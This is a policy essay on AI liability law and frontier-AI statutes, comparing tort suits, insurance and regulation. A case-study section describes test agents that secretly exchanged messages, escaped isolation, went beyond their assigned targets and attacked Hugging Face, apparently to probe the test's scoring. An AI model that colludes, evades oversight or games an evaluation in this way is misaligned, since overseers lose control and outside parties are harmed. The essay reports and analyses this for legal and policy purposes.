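Schulman's answer could affect dozens of claims in OpenAI's home state, but other judges may disagree with him. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims from attorneys general, who sued in June in Florida and in October in the other eight. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so at least one of these cases goes beyond conversations with users.

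Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), included negligent entrustment, a claim more common against people who lend a car to a dangerous driver. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on April 8, the day before she sued. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

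That order protected a known person from a known user. Nonprofit groups are now asking for something much broader. In November they filed suit in San Francisco against five companies under nuisance and unfair-business law, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Few judges are likely to want to decide whether to stop that development based on evidence about harm that mostly hasn't happened.

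Even lawsuits that end in settlement can reveal information that a regulator would struggle to get. Sharkey compares AI with prescription drugs, where injured patients' lawsuits have exposed hazards that the Food and Drug Administration missed during approval. She favors combining safety review before release with lawsuits afterward for AI too. But settlements often keep the evidence private, and they leave legal questions such as Conway's unresolved.

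### Changing tort law without creating a regulator

A legislature could settle by statute whether AI systems are products and leave the rest to the courts. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed doing this nationally in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. They could sue over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A business that uses someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill covers AI systems of any size and would let states keep stronger protections. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it, and Durbin is retiring, so other senators would have to revive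 it.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a bill for states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless the developer proves that someone else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee and that the alteration caused the harm. Courts would still use the state's existing tests for defects, but would also consider whether people could realistically oversee and stop the model, how well the developer secured it, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. A company couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, which has been the rule in California since January 2026.

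The bill also makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if each contributed to the injury. A victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. This helps victims when a small business has put a powerful model into its app and can't afford the damages.

The bill would require developers to keep six years of records on testing, model behavior and incidents, although it creates no regulator. A court could hold missing records against them. The list of factors would also guide developers' decisions much as a safety standard does, but they would learn only in court whether they had done enough.

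The bill could cover more developers than Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) suggests. The paper describes the covered models as those trained with 10^26 operations and says that startups and university researchers would not be liable, but the bill defines a frontier model without any computing minimum. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and could cause death or other serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control. Anyone who develops or controls such a model counts as a frontier developer, so a university laboratory could qualify. A state that wants the narrower scope the paper describes would have to amend the bill.

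Critics object that AI-specific liability penalizes the technology. If an AI system and a nurse give the same wrong advice, the nurse's employer pays only if the nurse was careless. A stricter rule for the AI's developer could therefore push clinics toward human staff even where the AI makes fewer mistakes. The Future of Life Institute replies that cars, drugs and power tools already come under product liability, so AI companies would simply lose an exemption. This is a good argument for classifying AI as a product, particularly since courts would still weigh a design's benefits against its risks, but it is less convincing for the rest of the bill. The bill would let a court find a model defective even if its developer had matched the state of the art, and it would void contracts in which business customers agree to cover a frontier developer's liability. A legislator who accepts the comparison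 with cars could classify AI as a product without adopting those provisions.

### Why tort law weakens as harms grow

Many of the catastrophes that worry supporters of frontier legislation involve a criminal, so the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts are now considering this argument in smaller cases. After a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families brought seven suits against OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), they say the company flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't alert the authorities. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September.

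OpenAI faces similar claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a criminal's use of factual information from a chatbot shouldn't make anyone liable (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too.

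Courts generally treat a crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. The flagged account makes that defense harder in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Using such evidence also gives companies a reason to monitor users less closely, because plaintiffs can use what a company learns against it. A court could correct this by treating a failure to monitor as negligent in itself. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, developers' own warnings about misuse are good evidence that they foresaw it. But foreseeability doesn't always decide the case. Van der Merwe and his coauthors point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

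Other harms affect so many people that nobody has a practical claim. Someone who loses a bank password to an AI-assisted thief may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A false story that changes an election harms the public but gives an individual voter little to sue over. When one event injures a huge number of people, judges sometimes limit liability because they consider the total unfair or impossible to calculate.

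Even if victims can prove everything, a developer may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose courts never make mistakes, and a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the firm can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of harm is worthwhile for society, because it reduces the expected loss by $50 million. It would save the firm only $10 million, so a firm concerned only with its profits would turn it down.

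The precaution becomes worthwhile for the firm once it has more than $60 billion to lose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, so the problem is worse at smaller developers and at any large company that can keep its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. The example leaves out that executives may also care about their reputations or about preventing deaths. Still, a safety policy shouldn't depend on the developer being very rich or very conscientious.

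### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed wider use of punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These are payments on top of compensation, and courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without such conduct when a smaller accident shows that a developer took an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm too large for the firm or any insurer to cover. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

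In the invented example, compensation leaves out $80 million of the yearly expected loss. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a minor accident, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, that does $10 million in damage. A punitive award of $800 million after each minor accident would, on average, make up the missing $80 million each year. If the precaution halves both chances, the firm has good reason to buy it.

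| Rule in the invented example | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does the firm spend $30 million on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $10.5 million | No |
| Punitive award of $800 million per minor accident | $50.5 million | Yes |
| Punitive award limited to nine times compensation | $15 million | No |
| Compensation plus $16 billion of insurance | $18.5 million | No |
| Compensation plus $50 billion of insurance | $35.5 million | Yes |

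Each saving includes $500,000 from compensating fewer minor accidents. The insurance figures assume that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss and lowers the premium when the firm adopts the precaution.

The calculation works, but an award of 80 times the actual damage would probably not survive an appeal. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Courts may consider potential harm only to the plaintiff, but Weil's remedy depends on potential harm to everyone else. A statute could authorize such awards but couldn't remove the constitutional limits.

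The remedy also depends on minor accidents that reveal the larger danger. Rogue agents may cause such accidents, since a small break-in and a disastrous one could have the same cause. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may cause no small incidents before the large one. Even after a minor accident that reveals the danger, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and the two sides' experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Very large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents, so the system would work better alongside a duty to report them.

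Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. With their own money at stake, insurers would have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In the example, the insurance must exceed $39 billion, on top of the firm's own $20 billion, before the precaution pays for itself. American nuclear power operators, which are legally required to insure against accidents, can draw on only about $16 billion through their insurance and a shared pool, and Congress has capped their liability.

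AI developers would have trouble finding even that much. Insurers set prices from many independent past losses, but AI catastrophes have no loss history, and one flaw could affect every customer of a model at once. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a legislature required more coverage than anyone would sell, only developers rich enough to set aside the money themselves could continue. A lower requirement would at least pay the victims of medium-sized accidents and give insurers a reason to examine developers' safeguards, but it would leave most of a $100 billion loss uncovered.

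## Deciding whether a dedicated law is needed

A gap in general law isn't enough to justify a new statute. Companies must spend money to comply with a new statute, legislators may write it badly, and courts might close the gap without it. Economists' standard method for comparing lawsuits with safety rules favors rules for the largest AI risks. The main objection is that legislatures are unlikely to write the rules an economist would recommend.

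### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argues that four factors determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know far more than any legislature about how they train and test their models. This favors liability, because liability lets companies choose their own precautions. But a company can only guard against a risk it notices. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents were probably responsible. Governments also have some information that developers lack, such as classified intelligence about hostile hackers. An office that received incident reports from every developer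 could spot a pattern that no single company would see.

The strongest argument for regulating catastrophic risks is that a developer can't pay more in damages than it has. This argument doesn't apply to most chatbot injuries, because the large developers can easily afford the damages.

An AI company's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on how easily victims can trace the harm to it. A family with a teenager's chat logs knows which company to sue, but the victims of an engineered disease might never learn that whoever made it had used AI. Accidents during testing fall somewhere in between. OpenAI hadn't publicly disclosed most of the incidents that California cites in its lawsuit. Many of them may have harmed nobody, but anyone harmed would have trouble suing over an intrusion they hadn't heard about.

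Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts do nothing until someone sues, while a regulator spends money every year. That advantage shrinks when only a handful of companies need supervision. A law that made ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether a law has reduced the risk by so little, so legislators have to judge whether the required precautions would plausibly work.

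Shavell thought governments had mostly made sensible choices by these standards. They leave ordinary accidents to lawsuits and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier models don't fit neatly into either group, because the same model can give one person bad medical advice and help another attack a power grid.

### Using both at once

A legislature can use both liability and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) showed that neither is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or can't pay.

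In an invented example, a regulator can't tell a fairly safe laboratory, A, from a more dangerous one, B. Basic precautions cost $10 million a year and thorough ones $40 million. The harm A is expected to cause each year is $30 million without precautions, $10 million with basic ones and $5 million with thorough ones. For B, the figures are $200 million, $100 million and $20 million. Each laboratory expects to pay for only 40 percent of the harm it causes, because many victims never sue.

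| Rule in the invented example | Lab A's precautions | Lab B's precautions | Yearly cost of precautions and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Thorough | $90 million |
| Basic precautions required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $130 million |
| Thorough precautions required, no liability | Thorough | Thorough | $105 million |
| Basic precautions required, plus liability | Basic | Thorough | $80 million |

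Combining the rule with liability is cheapest because the rule makes A take basic precautions and the threat of damages makes B go beyond them. But if B expected to pay for only 20 percent of the harm it caused, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, it would take only basic precautions. The regulator would then do better to require thorough precautions from both laboratories.

Regulation and tort law can also strengthen each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts treat breaking a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one can have to pay damages as well as a fine. They give tort law a "subsidiary" role and, if they had to choose, would probably prefer regulation for frontier AI.

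California's SB 53 is weaker than any of the rules in the example because it sets no minimum precautions. Its disclosure duties give the government more information and may help an enforcer discover what went wrong, but they don't address a developer's inability to pay for the harm it causes. For catastrophes, Shavell's reasoning supports stronger rules than SB 53, such as required safeguards or compulsory insurance. It assumes that the regulator is trying to reduce harm and has a reasonable idea how to do it.

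### Dickinson's case for general law

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) attacks that assumption. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legislators should normally leave new technology to the common law (the law that judges develop case by case) and to broad statutes such as those against deception. He thinks new tools rarely create new kinds of wrong. A chatbot's false accusation, for example, resembles a misprint that a Georgia court considered in 1983. The court allowed a libel claim over a telephone book that had printed an auto shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear," and the publisher's responsibility didn't depend on a person having composed the insult.

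Courts can also infer carelessness when nobody can find the fault inside a complicated machine, if the accident is of a kind that doesn't normally happen without carelessness. This doctrine is called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the software bug. Dickinson also mentions a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing it.

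These are good answers for libel and car crashes. They are less helpful for a disaster that leaves the developer bankrupt, because a better way of proving fault doesn't give the developer more money to pay victims. Dickinson accepts that some new laws are necessary, but he thinks they should be rare, modest and general. His reasons for distrusting more specific laws are the serious challenge to frontier legislation.

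### Past panics

Dickinson's first reason is historical. He sees the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in the responses to earlier media and to AI. The Catholic Church initially praised the printing press as a "divine art," then made printers seek approval and banned books once reformers began using it. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion." In 1954 senators held hearings on comic books and juvenile crime, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government regulation.

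Elevators are a closer comparison, because they could kill people. Courts first applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to them. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of them odd. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

But early elevators were dangerous, and some of the laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, as Dickinson acknowledges in a footnote. He doesn't show that negligence suits alone would have made elevators as safe. The choice of examples matters too. American companies sold asbestos for decades after evidence of its dangers emerged, and lawsuits later bankrupted many of them before they had paid their victims in full. In the early 1960s, federal regulators kept thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of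 babies elsewhere. Past cases give legislators reason to check whether a danger is real, but they don't show how often a feared danger turns out to be harmless.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, offer a different version of the panic argument. They write that in an ordinary moral panic, officials and the press exaggerate the threat from some unpopular group, whereas the loudest warnings about AI come from executives and scientists at the AI companies, whose products seem more valuable if people think they could end civilization. Luccioni and LaCroix favor adapting existing regulation. Companies may well exaggerate to sell their products, but that motive doesn't make a warning false, and legislators can now examine incidents that have happened. Dickinson based his article on remarks he gave in January 2025, eighteen months before the attack on Hugging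 Face.

### What lawmakers can't know

The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among millions of people and that much of it is never written down. Dickinson says that to regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand the sensors, the software, and how much risk each person would accept for a faster trip. People often don't know this until they have to choose. He says he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house.

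He also points out that after at least a century of research on alcohol, official reviews still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. If scientists can't settle that, he argues, legislators have little hope of getting generative AI right, and a law would turn their guess into a rule that punishes anyone who does something better.

The argument works best when the person making the choice also bears the risk, as when a homeowner buys too little insurance. A hospital that loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the AI developer's testing methods, and the developer couldn't learn from any market price how much the hospital would have paid to avoid the attack. Lawmakers don't need to know everyone's preferences to conclude that companies shouldn't be free to impose that kind of risk on strangers.

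Disclosure duties avoid much of the rest of the objection. SB 53 lets developers write the safety frameworks they must follow, so the people with the relevant knowledge still make the decisions, and others can learn from what they publish. A jury in a negligence case, which has to decide what a careful developer would have done, can also use published frameworks as evidence of what other developers do.

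Legislators writing a disclosure law still have to decide who must disclose, what they must disclose and which incidents count, and they can get those decisions wrong. A duty to follow a published plan also gives companies a reason to keep the plan vague, because a vague plan commits them to less. Even so, disclosure reduces how much lawmakers need to know, and a mistaken disclosure law would do less harm than a mistaken ban.

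Luccioni and LaCroix raise the related objection that "AI" refers to so many different things that any policy for governing it must fail. This is a fair criticism of a law about AI in general, but frontier statutes partly avoid it by covering a small class of models, usually defined by the amount of computation used to train them. That measure may become a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

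### Capture by the industry

Dickinson's third reason is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry." Capture can happen without bribery. A rule that moved $500 million from 100 million households to five companies would cost each household $5 and bring each company $100 million. The companies would hire lobbyists, and few households would notice.

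Companies' technical knowledge is a second source of influence. Regulators who don't understand a technology have to ask the people who build it, who tend to recommend their own practices. Smaller competitors may be unable to afford to comply with the resulting rules. Officials may also hope to work in the industry later, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting it.

Dickinson uses California's 2018 privacy law as his example. A wealthy real estate developer had threatened to put a strict privacy measure to the voters. Legislators rushed through their own version to head it off, and industry lobbyists helped soften that version. Large technology companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and they later lobbied the new agency that wrote the detailed rules. Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between no new law and whatever law Google would like.

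His own example doesn't quite support that. Although the industry made the privacy law weaker than the ballot measure, he says it meaningfully expanded Californians' rights and led other states to consider similar laws. Companies can also get what they want by preventing legislation, so the absence of a law isn't evidence that the public won.

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts are harder to capture than a single agency because many judges in many states decide tort cases. This is an advantage of general law, but industries have spent decades lobbying legislatures to limit tort claims, and AI companies have enough money to do the same.

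SB 53 fits part of the theory, since Dickinson would expect an established company like Anthropic to support a law that matches its existing practice. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, so it is a poor way to keep small competitors out. It also creates no licenses for a friendly regulator to grant. A licensing agency would have much more power over who may compete, so companies would have far more to gain from influencing it.

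Even an agency that no company controls may enforce the law unfairly. Dickinson warns that officials choose their targets for political reasons or publicity, and that a new statute gives them more power to do so. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out. But California's deception and nuisance claims are based on general law. Broad terms such as "unfair" give an attorney general more discretion in choosing targets than a rule that sets deadlines for specific reports.

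### Laws that outlive the technology

The last objection is that rules can become outdated because agencies have to go through so much analysis, public comment and litigation to update them that they may give up, a problem legal scholars call ossification. This affects specific rules most. A speed limit of 65 tells drivers exactly what to do, but someone has to change the number when conditions change, while courts can adjust the meaning of "drive at a reasonable speed" for a century without anyone rewriting it. Dickinson therefore prefers broad standards for technology that changes quickly.

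His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Congress wrote it in 1986 mainly to protect government and financial systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. It punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access." Once computers were common at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke the office computer policy had committed a federal crime. Courts disagreed about this for years. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license-plate database for personal reasons.

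The story is alarming, but it is a poor argument for broad standards. The trouble came from a vague phrase that prosecutors could stretch and an amendment that greatly widened the law. A more specific definition of hacking would have prevented much of it. Montana, by contrast, tried a broad standard for speeding. From 1995 it required only that daytime drivers keep to a reasonable and prudent speed, until the state's highest court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers couldn't tell what it prohibited.

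General law doesn't always keep up either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a tort claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. Megan Garcia's claim settled, so it produced no appeals ruling for other courts to follow. Legislators can limit the damage from an outdated statute by making it expire unless they renew it. SB 53 instead relies on an annual state review of its definitions, which is weaker because it helps only if the legislature acts on the advice.

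### The Hugging Face attack

The four objections and Shavell's four factors are easier to judge against particular events. The attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) reports that the company concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

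In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

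Officials have responded mainly under general law, through the FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke any law.

### The two cases under both kinds of law

A hypothetical case for comparison is a 15-year-old in California who seriously harmed herself in the same month, after weeks of conversations in which a companion chatbot encouraged her to do so. The laws in the table were in force then. The third and fourth rows include California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, because SB 53 would not help her. Both statutes took effect on January 1, 2026.

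| | Attack on Hugging Face | Teenager harmed by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **General law: duties before the harm** | Take reasonable care; don't break into computers; don't deceive the public about safety | Take reasonable care; don't deceive or treat customers unfairly; supply a reasonably safe product, if courts treat the chatbot as one |
| **General law: who could act afterward** | Hugging Face, the FTC, state attorneys general, and prosecutors if they could prove intent | The teenager and her family, the FTC, and the state attorney general |
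| **Law written for AI: duties before the harm** | SB 53: publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models used inside the company | SB 243: maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm; remind users known to be minors that the chatbot isn't human |
| **Law written for AI: who could act afterward** | California's attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
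| **What general law misses** | Many accidental intrusions, and losses that are only financial | Little in principle, but a case is slow and causation is hard to prove |
| **What the law written for AI misses** | Any required standard for containing agents, and perhaps any duty to report this attack | Some protections for minors whose age the company doesn't know |

Hugging Face would have a harder time in court than it might seem. The federal hacking law lets victims sue, but it applies to intentional access. OpenAI told its agents to attack targets in a test, and would argue it never meant them to attack Hugging Face. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that the agents were following instructions would help a plaintiff, though an instruction to attack one target doesn't obviously authorize an attack on another.

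Negligence doesn't require intent, but courts often refuse to compensate financial losses unless the defendant also injured a person or damaged property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to reject claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that the intruders damaged its data or systems. If its only loss was the cost of investigating the attack, it might recover nothing even if OpenAI had been careless. So although general law forbids deliberate hacking and requires care, a careless company whose agents hack someone might not be liable under either rule.

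SB 53 should have helped here, since it expressly covers internal use of models that might escape oversight. It required OpenAI to write a plan for that risk and follow it. But the law sets no security standard for tests, and the plan only has to address catastrophic risk. A company could follow its plan and still run a test that its agents escaped from.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. SB 53 requires a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, or when a loss of control kills or injures someone. Neither happened. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The secret message board might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone or that the attack showed no such increase in risk. If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from the discovery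 to report, or until August 4 if counted from July 20. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

This supports Dickinson's point about foresight. Legislators wrote the definition in September 2025, and within a year it may have failed to cover the most prominent loss of control so far. A court can't simply add a new kind of incident to the list, but the legislature could fix the definition by requiring reports of unauthorized intrusions even when nobody gets hurt. It wouldn't need to predict how the next intrusion will happen.

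Two other frontier laws would have made little difference on that date. New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act had required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents, but the European Commission couldn't fine them under those rules until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack. It is also debatable how the duties apply to models in internal tests.

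The teenager's position is better. She has chat logs and a known defendant that can probably afford to pay, so liability suits her case fairly well on Shavell's factors. SB 243 strengthens her case, because she could point to a missing safeguard instead of asking a jury to decide what a careful company would have done. When Sewell Setzer died in Florida in February 2024, neither California statute existed, and his mother had to rely on general law.

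Suppose the July attack had been much worse, and the agents had shut down hospitals, killed 60 people and caused $100 billion in damage. SB 53 would clearly require a report, but only afterward, and a fine of $1 million per violation would be tiny compared with the damage. Negligence claims would be easier to bring because people had died, but the developer might have no money left to pay them. Neither SB 53 nor general law would have required a specific safeguard before the test began. The best argument from a disaster of that size is therefore for a dedicated law stronger than SB 53.

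## Choosing the scope, duties and enforcement of a dedicated law

A legislator who wants a law that goes further than SB 53 has to decide whom it covers, what they must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't. A weak choice on one of these can undo a good choice on another, since even a large fine has no effect if the model falls outside the law's definitions.

The main federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table compares the version introduced that day with the three state laws, as well as California's vetoed SB 1047 and the European Union's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. For New York's law, the RAISE Act, the table uses the version its legislature passed in March 2026.

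| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Bill; most duties start a year after enactment |
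| **Training operations** | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Presumption above 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| **Further test for the heaviest duties** | None | Over $500 million revenue last year | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Revenue and AI spending over three years |
| **Harm in view** | Mass casualties or at least $500 million damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large effects on health, safety, rights or society; no number | Close to SB 53, with cyberweapons added |
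| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly | None | None | Yearly | No yearly audit; the European Commission can evaluate models | Yearly, plus six-monthly safety assessments of the biggest developers |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, including contractors | Yes | No special rules | Yes | Yes, under general EU law | None |
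| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

### Measuring models by computation

Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will need before they start it, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Computation is therefore a convenient trigger for duties that should begin early.

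Outsiders usually have to estimate the figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and chips in a large training run average perhaps a third of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 95 days.

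GPT-4 therefore falls above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American threshold of 10^26. A company that trained a model the same way today would have to evaluate it for serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents under the EU's rules, but the model wouldn't count as a frontier model under SB 53.

The American compute threshold is getting easier to reach. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, could cross it in about five weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $170 million. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if the computation also cost more than $100 million. If the rental price fell below about $1.20, the bill would not have covered the same training run, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

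### How capable models can escape the threshold

Better training methods let a developer do more with less computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each of the 14.8 trillion pieces of text in its training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per piece of text, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. Even if the extra training had doubled the total, R1 would have stayed below both the European and American thresholds.

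The EU treats its threshold as a presumption. The Commission can add a model below it, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model shouldn't be included. The American state laws use a fixed number. California must start yearly reviews of its definitions by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but only the legislature can change them.

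The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. That seems like a mistake, because as training gets more efficient, a regulator is likely to find dangerous models below the threshold as well as harmless ones above it, and this official could exempt the harmless ones but not bring the dangerous ones under the law.

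A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training run and any later changes to that model, so the large model's computation doesn't clearly count toward a separate small one. A company could keep the large model for itself and sell the small one. The large model would still make it a frontier developer, but it might not have to publish a report on the model that people actually use.

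The developer would not have to publish that report for the large model either, because SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require it only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to outsiders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring a large developer's safety plan to cover its own use of its models. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months, which the state keeps confidential. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the European market, so they give less protection against a model that its developer never releases.

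None of these thresholds counts the computation a company uses to run a finished model. The Hugging Face attack suggests that more than a thousand agents working together for days may accomplish things that a single copy can't, but their work adds nothing to the training total.

The American definitions also don't easily cover someone who alters another company's model. A startup that downloads a model above the threshold and removes its safeguards with a little extra training has created a dangerous product, but has itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered people who modified a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing safeguards typically takes far less than that, so a computation test is the wrong way to address this problem.

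### Adding a revenue test

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act considers both revenue and spending on AI development over the past 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

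In these invented examples, every company has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Invented developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Large under SB 53? | Status under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with almost no products | $15 million | $20 million | $4 billion | No | Lowest tier |
| Fast-growing chatbot company | $300 million | $450 million | $3 billion | No | Large |
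| Retailer with its own model | $40 billion | $120 billion | $700 million | Yes | Lowest tier |
| Leading AI company | $30 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion | Yes | Very large |

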